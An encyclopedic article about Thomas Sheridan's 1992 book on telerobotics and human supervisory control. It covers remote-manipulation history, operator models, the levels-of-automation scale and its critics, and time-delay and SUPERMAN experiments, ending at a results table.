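# Thomas B. Sheridan's Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control (1992)

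## What the book is, how it is organized and how it was received

*Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) is a book by Thomas B. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about people who direct and monitor machines that do part of their work by themselves. These machines include robot arms used undersea or in orbit, airliners, and nuclear power plants. MIT Press published the hardback on 12 August 1992 and a paperback in January 2003. Catalogues list the hardback at either 393 or 415 pages, probably because only some count the front matter.

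Sheridan earned his doctorate at MIT in 1959, with a thesis on the dynamics of human operators, and stayed there for most of his career. By 1992 he was professor of engineering and applied psychology, and the book draws on both fields, as well as on three decades of experiments by Sheridan and his colleagues in MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. MIT Press described it as a reference work bringing together theories and technologies from several fields of application, with experiments and hardware as examples.

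Sheridan had covered some of the book's subjects in earlier papers. *Telerobotics* (1989), a 21-page survey in the control engineering journal *Automatica*, covered remote manipulation and supervisory control together. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* (1987), a paper on research needs for space, contained a short history of the field, a set of definitions and an argument about how people and robots should divide the work.

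### Remote hands before 1992

Before 1945 the only remote manipulators were crude machines for earth moving and construction. Nuclear research then created a need to handle radioactive material safely from a distance. Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built devices that let a worker outside a shielded "hot cell" move objects inside it. The first were electric arms that the operator controlled with a bank of on-off switches, according to *Telerobotics*, a 2016 robotics handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues. The operator could not feel what the arms touched, and the work was slow and awkward.

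Goertz then coupled two identically shaped arms through gears, linkages and cables. The operator moved the "master" arm by hand, the "slave" arm in the cell copied the movement, and forces and vibrations travelled back through the same mechanism. This mechanical connection gave the operator a sense of touch but kept the two arms close together. Electrical and hydraulic servomechanisms, which are motors that continually correct their own position, soon replaced the cables. Adding closed-circuit television let the operator sit at any distance. The US Navy put manipulators on submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers as the work went deeper.

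Sheridan dates the first demonstrations of what engineers later called telepresence to the mid-1950s, although the publications he cites for them run from 1964 to 1973. The demonstrations included hands with jointed fingers, pairs of arms working together, and a head-mounted display that turned the remote camera with the operator's head. Some arms reflected force in all six degrees of freedom (three of movement and three of rotation).

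Working in space added a delay that better hardware could not remove. A radio signal takes more than a second to travel each way between Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of each movement well after commanding it. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly such a delay disrupts remote handling, and operators soon met the same problem on a real mission with Surveyor, an early lunar lander. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that operators send goals instead of movements and leave a computer at the far end to carry them out. They saw a use for this even without any delay, because a gripper that is about to drop something has to react faster than a distant person can, and a local computer is fast enough.

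In the 1960s NASA funded a large teleoperator effort as part of its nuclear rocket project, but that project ended, and remote manipulation in space received little support through the 1970s. Computers came into use in manipulation through other work. Factories began to use simple assembly-line robots around 1970, mostly for spot welding and paint spraying, and by 1980 some of these had force sensors in the wrist and primitive vision. In France, Jean Vertut and Philippe Coiffet built a nuclear manipulator, the MA 23, whose computer could impose virtual walls and guides on the operator's movements, much as a jig guides a carpenter's saw. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Antal Bejczy's group coupled a master and a slave that differed in shape, so a computer had to translate between the operator's hand and the remote tool.

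In 1987 Sheridan was critical of the field's progress. Master-slave arms looked much as they had for forty years. Engineers had touch sensors in the laboratory but little idea of how to use them, and operators still judged depth poorly through a camera. Control of an arm remained separate from control of the vehicle carrying it, although infants easily coordinate their arms with the movement of their bodies. Researchers had demonstrated simple forms of computer-aided manipulation under a human supervisor, but they understood so little about how people and computers cooperate that Sheridan thought the field hardly deserved the word "telerobot", which "we employ with such abandon".

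The book came out while the technology was still young. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, the first telerobotic system flew in space in 1993, the year after publication, when the space shuttle *Columbia* carried the German ROTEX experiment. Signals took six to seven seconds round trip, which ruled out force feedback to the operator. The robot relied on its own sensors for fine corrections, and people on the ground used predictive displays, which showed where the arm would be once the delayed commands took effect.

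### What the terms mean

A *teleoperator* is a machine that extends a person's sensing and handling to a distant place. Sheridan's 1987 definition requires at least artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and channels of communication to and from the operator. Under *direct manual control*, the person continuously commands every movement. *Telepresence* is the ideal of sensing and display good enough to make the operator feel physically present at the remote site. Sheridan noted a stricter definition, met by no equipment of the 1980s, which also requires the machine to match the dexterity of the operator's bare hands.

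A *telerobot* is a teleoperator that carries out parts of a task by itself under a human supervisor. Sheridan compared this arrangement to that of a boss and a subordinate. The boss communicates goals, constraints, plans, orders, assumptions, suggestions and what to do if something goes wrong. The subordinate reports what it has accomplished and where it is having trouble, and supplies raw sensory data when asked. Between reports, it works from its instructions and what it senses.

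Two computers make this possible. The computer with the human supervisor communicates in terms a person can easily follow, and it can assess, predict and advise. The computer with the telerobot turns instructions into movements. Since the supervisor no longer has to steer, they can oversee several telerobots from a single station.

*Supervisory control* is the general name for a relationship between people and computers. In Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in an encyclopedia article titled *Supervisory control*, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it. The computer runs the control loop, repeatedly reading a sensor, comparing the reading with the target, and driving a motor or valve to reduce the difference. A pilot is a supervisor in this sense when he or she sets an altitude and lets the autopilot hold it, but not when holding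 it by hand as part of the loop.

In discussions of remote manipulation, Sheridan treated supervisory control and telerobotics as nearly the same thing, except that the subordinate in supervisory control does not have to be remote. It therefore makes sense for one book to cover nuclear plants and airliners as well as robot arms on the sea floor.

Other writers use "telerobot" more loosely than Sheridan does, which can mislead readers who know the later literature. In the National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a chapter of a report on virtual reality, a telerobot is any robot that a person controls at a distance, however little it does by itself. The chapter credits the narrower usage to "Sheridan (1992c)". In its reference list, 1992c is "Defining our terms", a three-page note in the journal *Presence*, and the book is 1992a. (The list for another chapter of the same report labels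 the book 1992c.) Niemeyer and colleagues also use the broad sense, and describe telerobotics as a spectrum from direct control to supervisory control, with various kinds of shared control in between.

### The chapters and the argument

The book has an introduction followed by four chapters. The first of these is "Theory and Models of Supervisory Control: Frameworks and Fragments", and its modest subtitle seems to reflect Sheridan's view of such models. In *Automation*, an undated statement on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he wrote that no single model of supervisory control exists, only many partial ones that fit different functions of the supervisor, such as planning or monitoring. He compared the task to modelling "management", where nobody expects one model to cover everything.

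"Supervisory Control of Anthropomorphic Teleoperators for Space, Undersea, and Other Applications" comes next. Anthropomorphic here means modeled roughly on human arms and hands. In its description of the book, MIT Press singles out two problems with these machines: getting sensory information back to the operator and controlling the remote device with enough dexterity.

The third chapter, "Supervisory Control in Transportation, Process, and Other Automated Systems", covers vehicles and industrial plants, where the supervisor may be sitting inside the machine. The last chapter, "Social Implications of Telerobotics, Automation, and Supervisory Control", turns from system performance to the people who work in the system or live with it. Sheridan calls much of the damage automation can do to them "alienation".

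The book continues an argument Sheridan had made by 1987, when he wrote that casting the problem as humans versus robots was "simplistic, unproductive and self-defeating". MIT Press similarly says the book moves beyond the "simplistic notion of humans versus automation" toward cooperation between the two.

Sheridan argued for cooperation between humans and machines, using work in space as an example. Some people wanted to automate all of this work, but many tasks are too unpredictable for a preprogrammed machine, and others come up only once, so a special machine for each would be too expensive and heavy. Human perception and planning are therefore necessary, but sending people into space is dangerous and requires expensive life support. Operating the machine from the ground with a joystick avoids both problems, but the operator sees and feels too little and handles things clumsily. Sheridan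 concluded that the useful question was how to combine human and artificial sensing, thinking and action, which he thought research had hardly begun to address.

This argument is hard to fault for the machines of 1987, and the National Research Council committee reached much the same position eight years later. It said engineers did not use robots for everything because robots were not capable enough, and that many robotics researchers had turned to telerobotics "partly out of frustration". But the committee also held that the long-term goal of robotics was highly autonomous machines, which makes the human supervisor sound temporary. Sheridan went further in the other direction, writing that automation "has not replaced people and never will".

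The 1987 argument shows that people are necessary as long as machines cannot cope with unpredictable work, but it gives no reason why machines never could. The point about one-off tasks may hold for longer because it concerns cost, but it too weakens if programming a machine for a new job becomes cheap.

A diagram that MIT lecturers later taught under Sheridan's name leaves more room for change. It appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, a set of slides from a 2004 course. One axis runs from fully manual to fully automatic, the other from completely predictable tasks to unpredictable ones. Predictable work done by hand is menial labor, which automation does best. Humans do best at unpredictable work. Fully automatic work on unpredictable tasks belongs to the "ultimate robot". Supervisory control is a "frontier" in this space, which suggests that its position can change.

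### Reviews and later use

Three journals published reviews of the book within two years, each under the book's own title. F. E. Collis (1993) wrote a one-page notice for *Robotica* that gave the price as £35.95. David A. Mindell (1993), who later became a historian of technology at MIT, reviewed it for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. Ron W. Daniel (1994) reviewed it for *Automatica*, which had published Sheridan's survey five years earlier. The journals range from robotics to control theory to the social study of technology, as do the book's chapters.

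In 1995, the National Research Council chapter referred readers to the book as a recent survey of the whole field, including remote arms and vehicles, low-level and supervisory control, and real-time computing. The chapter cites the book again at the start of its section on manipulator hardware, as a review with similar categories, so the book evidently covers the mechanics of robot arms as well as their human operators.

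M. Cummings and R. J. Hansman taught a graduate course on the book's subject at MIT in spring 2004. The syllabus, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Human Supervisory Control of Automated Systems* (2004), lists Sheridan's book only once, as a reading for lecture 24 of 26, on social implications. The other reading for that lecture was an article on accountability and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated aid recommends. The course's required text was *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* by Christopher Wickens and Justin Hollands.

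For the technical subjects, the instructors mostly chose newer work. They assigned a 2000 paper that Sheridan wrote with Raja Parasuraman and Wickens on levels of automation, and articles from 2000 and 2002 on nuclear plants. Aircraft displays and control rooms change a lot in twelve years, so those parts of the book may have become outdated first. The reading list is weak evidence of this, though, because instructors also choose readings that are short and easy to assign.

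The lecture covered much more than factories and cockpits. The book is the first reference on its slides, which also list several of Sheridan's issues for the future, including who keeps responsibility and how far a design should constrain the operator's free will. Much of the rest concerns weapons. One slide shows a display for retargeting missiles in flight. Another describes Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people were more willing to give electric shocks to someone they could not see, and remote control raises the same worry about distance.

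Researchers still cite the book. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (August 2026) cites it alongside work on trust between people and robots and comparisons of joysticks with touch screens. Researchers also draw on Sheridan's vocabulary from his other work. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", returns to the distinction between direct teleoperation and supervisory control in a work Sheridan wrote with co-authors. In that work, the loop was an actual circuit of sensor, controller and actuator, and a diagram showed where the person joined it. *Humanwashing* criticizes writers who now put humans "in" or "on" the loop without making clear what those people control.

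Engineers also continue to test supervisory control against manual control. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), a virtual reality study, people moved objects with a simulated lunar arm while monitoring something else. They either steered the arm with a joystick or selected targets by looking at them and let the arm move automatically. Supervisory control was considerably more efficient for repetitive handling and more accurate for coarse placement. The joystick worked better for tasks that required precision, probably because the eye tracker could locate targets only roughly and the arm's automatic movement added further error.

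## Models of the human supervisor

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what to do, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors how the computer carries it out, intervenes when the job ends or goes wrong, and learns from the result. Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御における人の役割* ("The human role in supervisory control"), credits the list to the 1992 book, but it had already appeared, with "instructing" in place of "teaching", in Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the report of a workshop that Sheridan chaired.

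In a hypothetical example, an operator has to heat a tank of chemicals to 80°C and hold it there for two hours. The operator plans by choosing the target, the speed of heating and the temperature at which to stop. The operator then teaches the control computer by entering these settings, and monitors the temperature while the computer opens and closes a steam valve. If the reading climbs past 85°C although the computer has ordered the valve shut, the operator intervenes by cutting off the steam by hand, and can then either finish the job manually or give the computer a new goal, such as cooling the tank. Afterwards the operator learns that this valve sticks, and plans to test it before the next batch.

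The functions also repeat on three time scales. The shortest loop is within monitoring, where an odd reading makes the operator look again or slightly adjust the target that the computer is holding. As Inagaki notes, operators can miss the reading or misinterpret it. A longer loop runs from intervening back to teaching, when the operator has to work out what has happened and give new instructions. The operator may diagnose the problem wrongly or not at all. The longest loop connects learning with planning the next job. After a run of successes, people may plan carelessly or change the procedures on their own authority.

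The boundaries between the functions are partly a matter of taste. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Sheridan listed six, with discovering that the computer has failed or finished as a separate function. More importantly, such a list shows a designer what the supervisor has to do but doesn't predict how well or how quickly a person will do it. To predict that, Sheridan and others borrowed mathematics from control engineering and decision theory.

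### The mental model as an estimator

The operator sees the state of the tank only through instrument readings, which contain errors. The operator interprets these readings using a *mental model*, an internal picture of how the system works and what it will do next. Sheridan's 1984 diagrams show a mental model inside the operator and a computer model of the same process inside the automatic controller. Control engineers call the computer's version an estimator, an observer or a Kalman filter, and the mathematics of the Kalman filter gives a precise idea of what a good mental model would do.

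An estimator works in two steps. It predicts the next state from the last estimate and the last command, and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

p = A x̂ + B u

x̂′ = p + K (y − C p)

Here x̂ is the old estimate of the state, u is the command, and p is the predicted state. A describes how the state changes by itself and B how the command changes it. The measurement is y, and C converts a state into the reading the instrument should show, so y − C p is the prediction error. K is the weight given to that error, and x̂′ is the new estimate.

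Suppose the operator expects 80°C and the thermometer shows 84°C. With K = 0.25, the new estimate is 80 + 0.25 × 4 = 81°C. A Kalman filter chooses K to minimize the expected squared error. In this simple case, K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the prediction and thermometer variances. If these variances are 1 and 3, K is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. K would be larger with a more accurate thermometer and smaller with a more accurate model.

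The formula also suggests that a supervisor could notice a fault when the readings keep missing the prediction in the same direction. Random errors in the thermometer push the reading above and below the prediction about equally often. If the valve is stuck open, the reading is repeatedly above the prediction, which means that A or B no longer describes the tank. An operator with a very small K would attribute each high reading to thermometer error and recognize the fault late.

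By around 1970 control engineers had modeled pilots in this way, as ideal controllers who use a Kalman filter to estimate the system's state between glances at their instruments. Such a model shows the best performance a person could achieve with a given picture of the system, but not whether real operators have anything like A, B and C in their heads.

Sheridan also proposed measures of how much knowledge an internal model contains and how accurate it is. If the tank could be in any of 16 states, an operator with no idea which has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. If the operator gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and the operator has 2.5 bits of what Sheridan called knowledge. An operator who gave the same probabilities to the wrong states would get the same figure. Sheridan therefore added *calibration*, the match between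 the model's probability for each state (here p) and a reference probability (q). One measure of the mismatch is the sum of q log(q/p) over all states. It becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to a state that can occur, which Sheridan thought sensible because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Applying any of this to a real operator requires finding out what the operator believes, which is hard. People often cannot describe what they know about a system, and their actions may contradict their descriptions. The workshop suggested asking operators for the probability of each possible response to each possible action, then checking the answers against events. An operator whose confident predictions often fail needs better training or better information. US weather forecasters had been giving probabilities and receiving such feedback for about 15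 years. However, in the statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan described the art of inferring mental models as "still very primitive" and added that some people might consider it impossible.

The designer's picture of the system can be wrong too. Sheridan and Hennessy proposed showing designers videotapes of real operations, stopping the tape and asking what the operators did next. They also mentioned a proposal to tell operators why equipment works as it does. This could help operators judge in an emergency whether overriding a safety interlock is acceptable.

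### How often to look

An estimate gets worse the longer the supervisor goes without a new reading, but each look takes time that the supervisor could spend on something else. Sheridan's *How often supervisor should sample* (1970) finds the interval between looks that maximizes a payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. It uses Bayesian preposterior analysis. Before looking, the supervisor considers everything that a look might reveal, finds the best control setting for each case, and averages the payoffs by their probabilities. The value of the look is the improvement in average payoff over acting without it.

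A much simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each check of the tank costs c, and the rate of loss from an uncorrected error grows as a times the time since the last check. Over an interval T the loss adds up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one check and dividing by T gives an average cost of

c/T + aT/2

The average cost per minute is lowest at T = √(2c/a). With c = 2 dollars and a = 0.01 dollars per minute squared, the operator should look every 20 minutes, at a cost of 20 cents a minute. Looking every 10 or 40 minutes raises the cost only to 25 cents a minute, so in this example a rough sense of timing is enough. If errors grow four times as fast, the best interval falls by half.

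Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested how close people come to the best strategy. Participants predicted a randomly drifting signal, choosing when to sample it and where to set a control. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared difference between the signal and the setting. They departed from the optimum in several consistent ways, and in particular tended to avoid long sampling intervals even when these were best.

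Sheridan and Rouse also asked what values of the task's parameters would have made each person's behavior closest to optimal. In the tank example, an operator who checks every 10 minutes acts as if a check cost 50 cents instead of two dollars. But the same behavior would be optimal if a check cost two dollars and errors grew four times as fast. The interval depends only on the ratio of c to a, so in a case this simple, one cannot tell from the timing alone whether the operator thinks checks are cheap or errors grow quickly.

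Trust may be part of the explanation. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators who do not trust the automation spend extra time checking it and may prefer to do the job themselves. Their behavior depends on how trustworthy the automation seems, whether or not that impression is correct. Operators can also rely on automation too much. The workshop report cites a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm, although the available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

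Most supervisors have several things to watch. In the 1960s John Senders and colleagues had people monitor four meters whose needles moved at different speeds. After hours of practice, people looked at each meter about as often as is necessary, according to information theory, to reconstruct its movements, though they were not aware of any such rule. In 1980 Kamil Tulga and Sheridan studied how people choose among tasks rather than how they monitor. Tasks with different values and deadlines appeared on a screen, participants could attend to only one at a time, and the experimenters compared the participants' choices with an optimizing model's.

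A person who falls short of an optimum has not necessarily chosen badly. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, varied the feedback people received in Tardast, a later computer task that also involves supervising several activities. Earlier research on Tardast had blamed people's losses on poor task management, but Neth and colleagues argued that the information itself could limit performance. The same doubt applies to any comparison with an ideal supervisor who knows the costs and dynamics exactly, because real people have to learn them as they work.

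### The 1984 workshop

Sheridan and Hennessy's report came out of a February 1983 workshop, where nine experts concluded that "no single or simple model" of supervisory control was appropriate at the time. Researchers had separate qualitative models for starting and stopping a process, tuning it, and managing faults. Nobody had applied any one model to more than one of these activities, and no model described planning, monitoring, intervening and the supervisor's other tasks together. The report called the results of a decade of modeling "not very promising" as a source of usable predictions.

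Part of the difficulty is that formal control theory requires equations for the process, a numerical statement of what counts as good performance, and a list of the means available. Participants in the workshop objected that nobody fully understands a real process. They also found that there are about as many definitions of good performance as there are people, and that most of them can be expressed only in vague words. An analyst could probably meet the theory's requirements for the tank, but not for a nuclear plant during an unfamiliar accident, which is when the supervisor matters most.

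The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who took part in the workshop, had distinguished three kinds of behavior. In skill-based behavior, a person reacts almost like a servomechanism. In rule-based behavior, a familiar situation triggers a familiar sequence of actions. In knowledge-based behavior, the person assesses the situation against the goals and weighs different strategies. Participants thought that researchers could model skill-based and rule-based behavior, but not yet knowledge-based behavior.

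In the terms of the book's "Frameworks and Fragments", the five functions are a framework because they cover the whole job but predict little. Estimation and sampling theory are fragments because each gives numbers for only one part of the job, and only when someone can specify the task. The workshop did not consider the effort to model supervisory control pointless, but saw it as a combination of many activities, which demands much more of a model than steering by hand does.

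### Sharing and trading control

In the models so far, the division of work between person and computer is given. Sheridan and his student William Verplank classified the possible divisions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Person and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times.

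Sheridan kept the distinction between shared and traded control in the 1992 book, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defense (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A computer that shares control with people can extend their abilities or relieve them of part of the load, while one that trades control with them can back them up or replace them. With shared control, designers have to decide which tasks to give to the computer, and with traded control, when to hand over and when to take back. The crew of a Patriot missile battery trades control when it switches the system from semi-automatic to fully automatic.

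Hawley and colleagues describe shared control as people and computer controlling different aspects of a system at once, while under the 1978 definition they work on the same task. By Hawley and colleagues' description, a driver who steers while adaptive cruise control manages the speed would be sharing control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, would say that the driver steers manually and has traded control of the speed to the automation. For them, sharing requires something like a steering wheel that applies gentle forces while the driver also turns it, so that both act on the same movement.

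They complain that even specialists now use "shared control" for any imperfect automation in which a person has an important role. Much of that is traded control, in which a person watches while the machine does the work. They also exclude from shared control warning systems, which advise the driver but leave the driver to act, and the stabilizing computers of some military aircraft, which do what no pilot could do alone. After debating the two designs for cars, the three agreed that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones.

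### Ten levels of automation

The 1978 report is best known for a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. Sheridan included the scale in the 1992 book, where he defined automation as the use of devices that "take the place of human organs of observation, decision, or effort" and objected to the popular idea that a system is either manual or automatic. The levels below paraphrase the version that Hawley and colleagues adapted from the book.

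| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
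| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Does everything by itself and ignores the operator |

If the operator of the tank is distracted at level 5, nothing happens, but at level 6 the computer acts anyway, so silence counts as consent. The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern who thinks of the options, 5 and 6 concern permission, and 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. These may not belong on a single scale, since a computer could in principle suggest nothing beforehand and still report everything it did.

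In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme by distinguishing four stages of a task: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the computer might collect and analyze all the readings from the tank but let the operator decide whether to cool it. Their list of levels refers to "decision/action alternatives", while the version adapted from the book refers only to "actions", so their list better covers computers that help people think.

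### Critics of the scale

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the revision did not go far enough. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that any single scale from human control to automation forces designers to give up one to get more of the other. He proposes two separate axes, so that a device can score high on both. Elevators and cameras, for example, are highly automated, but their users still feel in charge. Some cases belong at the extremes. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. For complex and poorly understood tasks, however, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control.

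This is a good objection to using the scale to describe whole machines, since a camera that sets its own focus and exposure can leave the photographer with more control over the picture. The trade-off is harder to avoid for a single decision. Even with a second axis, the cooling valve either opens without the operator's approval or it does not.

Shneiderman also writes that computer autonomy was the central goal of the 1978 levels. That seems unfair to Sheridan, whose 1983 workshop recommended giving well-defined tasks to computers and ill-defined ones to people, and criticized engineers for trying to automate whatever they could. But many readers did treat the higher levels as goals. Shneiderman cites a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for a development plan. He also quotes Sheridan expressing surprise in 2000 that people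 had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), object to more than the scale. They group supervisory control with adjustable autonomy, function allocation and several similar approaches, and argue that all of them use levels of autonomy both to judge the machine and to divide the work. Their alternative, coactive design, begins with *interdependence*, or how the people and machines doing a job depend on one another. The tank operator, for example, needs to know whether the valve really closed, however much of the job is automatic. The levels cover reporting only after the computer has acted, so they don't help much in finding such needs. The argument is weaker as a criticism of supervisory control itself, which Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967, eleven years before the scale, and whose five functions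 work without it.

The dispute filled a special journal issue in 2018, which opened with a paper by the engineer David Kaber. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms Kaber reviewed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss whether anyone has the data to predict human performance from a level of automation. They recall a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed plenty of such data would exist.

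Sheridan answered the critics in the same year. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He also gave the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels unsuited to their context. His remark of 2000 makes his denial believable, but the denial only addresses the use of the scale as a prescription, not Shneiderman's complaint that the line misleads even as a description.

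Engineers still design with levels of automation, though not necessarily these ten. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) start from the six levels for cars published by SAE, the automotive engineering society, and define each more exactly by the actions open to the automation. They simulate the driver with a general computer model of human thinking, then use a learning algorithm to reduce the simulated behavior to a small model. They treat driving as a game and search for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modeled driver does. If none exists, they refine the driver model or change what the automation can do.

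The guarantee covers only behavior that the small model includes, so they test each strategy again with the full simulated driver, which is still not a real driver. They call the arrangement shared control, although at some of the levels they describe, the car drives itself and returns control to the driver when necessary, which Sheridan and Verplank would have called trading.

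## Laboratory experiments on remote manipulation

Designers of a remote arm have to decide how much of the work the operator should do by hand. Sheridan's students at MIT studied this by giving people the same job under different arrangements and recording how long it took and what went wrong. They began in the 1960s with the effect of transmission delay.

### Moving and waiting

William Ferrell used a deliberately simple manipulator that could move in only two directions and close its jaws. In an early experiment he ran with Sheridan, people used it to grasp a small block with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. When there was a delay, people made one movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made another, rather than trying to steer continuously. This strategy is known as *move and wait*.

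It is sensible for an operator facing a delay to make a move, then wait to see the result before moving again. If an arm moves at 10 centimeters a second and the round-trip delay is 3 seconds, an operator who stops the arm on seeing it reach a block will overshoot by 30 centimeters, because the arm keeps moving during the delay. The correction is likely to overshoot too. But once the arm has been still for 3 seconds, the delayed picture is accurate, and the next move can start from a known position. Even a quarter-second delay can be enough to make people switch to this strategy.

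*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, reports that Ferrell's operators moved and waited so consistently that their completion times were predictable. The prediction requires only the length of the delay, the time the job takes without the delay, and the number of separate moves.

Suppose a job takes ten moves of 2 seconds each, and the operator waits out a 3-second delay after every move. The job takes 10 × (2 + 3) = 50 seconds, including 20 seconds of movement. A display that predicted the arm's position might let the operator string several moves together and wait only four times, which would reduce the total to 20 + 4 × 3 = 32 seconds. With a single command for the whole job and one wait for the result, the total would be 20 + 3 = 23 seconds, if the computer moved the arm at the same speed. This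 excludes the time needed to compose the command. If that takes more than 9 seconds, using the predictor would be faster, and if it takes more than 27, so would waiting after every move.

Black tested whether Ferrell's result held for a more conventional arm, the Argonne E-2, which had six degrees of freedom. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one tape through two video recorders with their heads 26.25 inches apart, recording on the first and playing back on the second. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. The half-inch peg, for example, went into a hole either 1 inch or 0.625 inches across. Black switched off the arm's force feedback and played white noise through the subjects' earphones to cover the motor noise.

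Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. Black also divided each task into getting the object, transporting it and positioning it, and found that delay consistently increased the share of time spent positioning. This fits the move-and-wait strategy, because an operator can cross open space in one blind move but needs several small corrections, each followed by a wait, to fit an object into a tight hole.

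Black compared the same people on the same tasks with and without the delay, so the delay almost certainly caused the difference. The size of the effect in real work is less clear. Black had tried longer jobs in preliminary trials, including joining nuts and bolts, but subjects tired when they did them under delay, so the main experiment used simpler ones. The results therefore come from fairly fresh operators and may understate the effect of delay over a working day.

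### Force that arrives late

Delayed force feedback can make the arm uncontrollable, whereas a delayed picture slows the operator down. By 1987 Sheridan considered this settled by both theory and experiment, citing Ferrell's 1966 work. Continuous force feedback does not work through a delay if the operator feels it in the hand that controls the arm.

The force causes trouble because it moves the hand, and any movement of the hand is also a command. In a simplified case, an operator tries to push 1 centimeter past the surface of a wall, and each centimeter past the surface returns enough force to move the hand back 1.5 centimeters. Without a delay, the push and the returned force balance with the hand 0.4 centimeters past the surface.

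With a 3-second delay, the operator feels nothing at first and pushes the full centimeter. Three seconds later the force arrives and drives the hand back to half a centimeter short of the wall. The remote arm retreats as well, so after another 3 seconds the force disappears and the hand moves forward again. The arm repeatedly hits the wall and retreats for as long as the operator keeps trying. If each centimeter of pushing moved the hand back only half a centimeter, the swings would die out.

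Moving and waiting does not solve this problem, because the delayed force moves the hand even when the operator means to hold still. As a compromise, Sheridan suggested that the system could return only sudden or unusually large forces, and only briefly, while reducing or cutting off the hand's influence on the remote arm. The master would then return to its position before the contact. Sheridan offered this as an idea for research and gave no results.

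### SUPERMAN

Supervisory control, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed it in 1967, avoids most of the waits. The group had already tried something similar in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), where the simulated arm could make some simple decisions by itself whenever the operator chose to let it. This helped when the task was hard to control directly.

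More than a decade later, Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, tested supervisory control with a real arm, a modified version of the model Black used. SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", was intended for undersea work. They estimated that beyond depths of about 40 meters, remotely controlled vehicles cost less per hour on the bottom than any alternative. But divers worked on average four times as fast as people using manipulators, so slow handling could cancel the saving.

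To teach SUPERMAN to remove a nut, the operator placed the remote hand on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and set the gripping force. The operator then turned the hand 180 degrees, recorded the new position, and instructed the arm to pull back and measure the resistance. If the force exceeded a chosen limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the cycle. Otherwise the nut was free. The computer stored these positions relative to where the hand was when the program started, so the same program worked on a nut in any orientation. For objects that stayed in place, such as the box for the nut, it stored fixed positions.

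Brooks and Sheridan compared this system with four kinds of manual control. The first two used a master-slave arm, with and without force feedback. In the third, a joystick set the speed and direction of the hand. In the fourth, the operator used switches to move the arm one degree of freedom at a time. People did six tasks with one or two camera views, repeating each condition five times, for 680 runs in total.

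| Task | Manual modes that supervisory control did not speed up |
|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Return the tool | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Master-slave with or without force feedback |
| Open or close a valve | None with one camera view; the simpler modes with two |
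| Dig with a shovel | Master-slave with or without force feedback |

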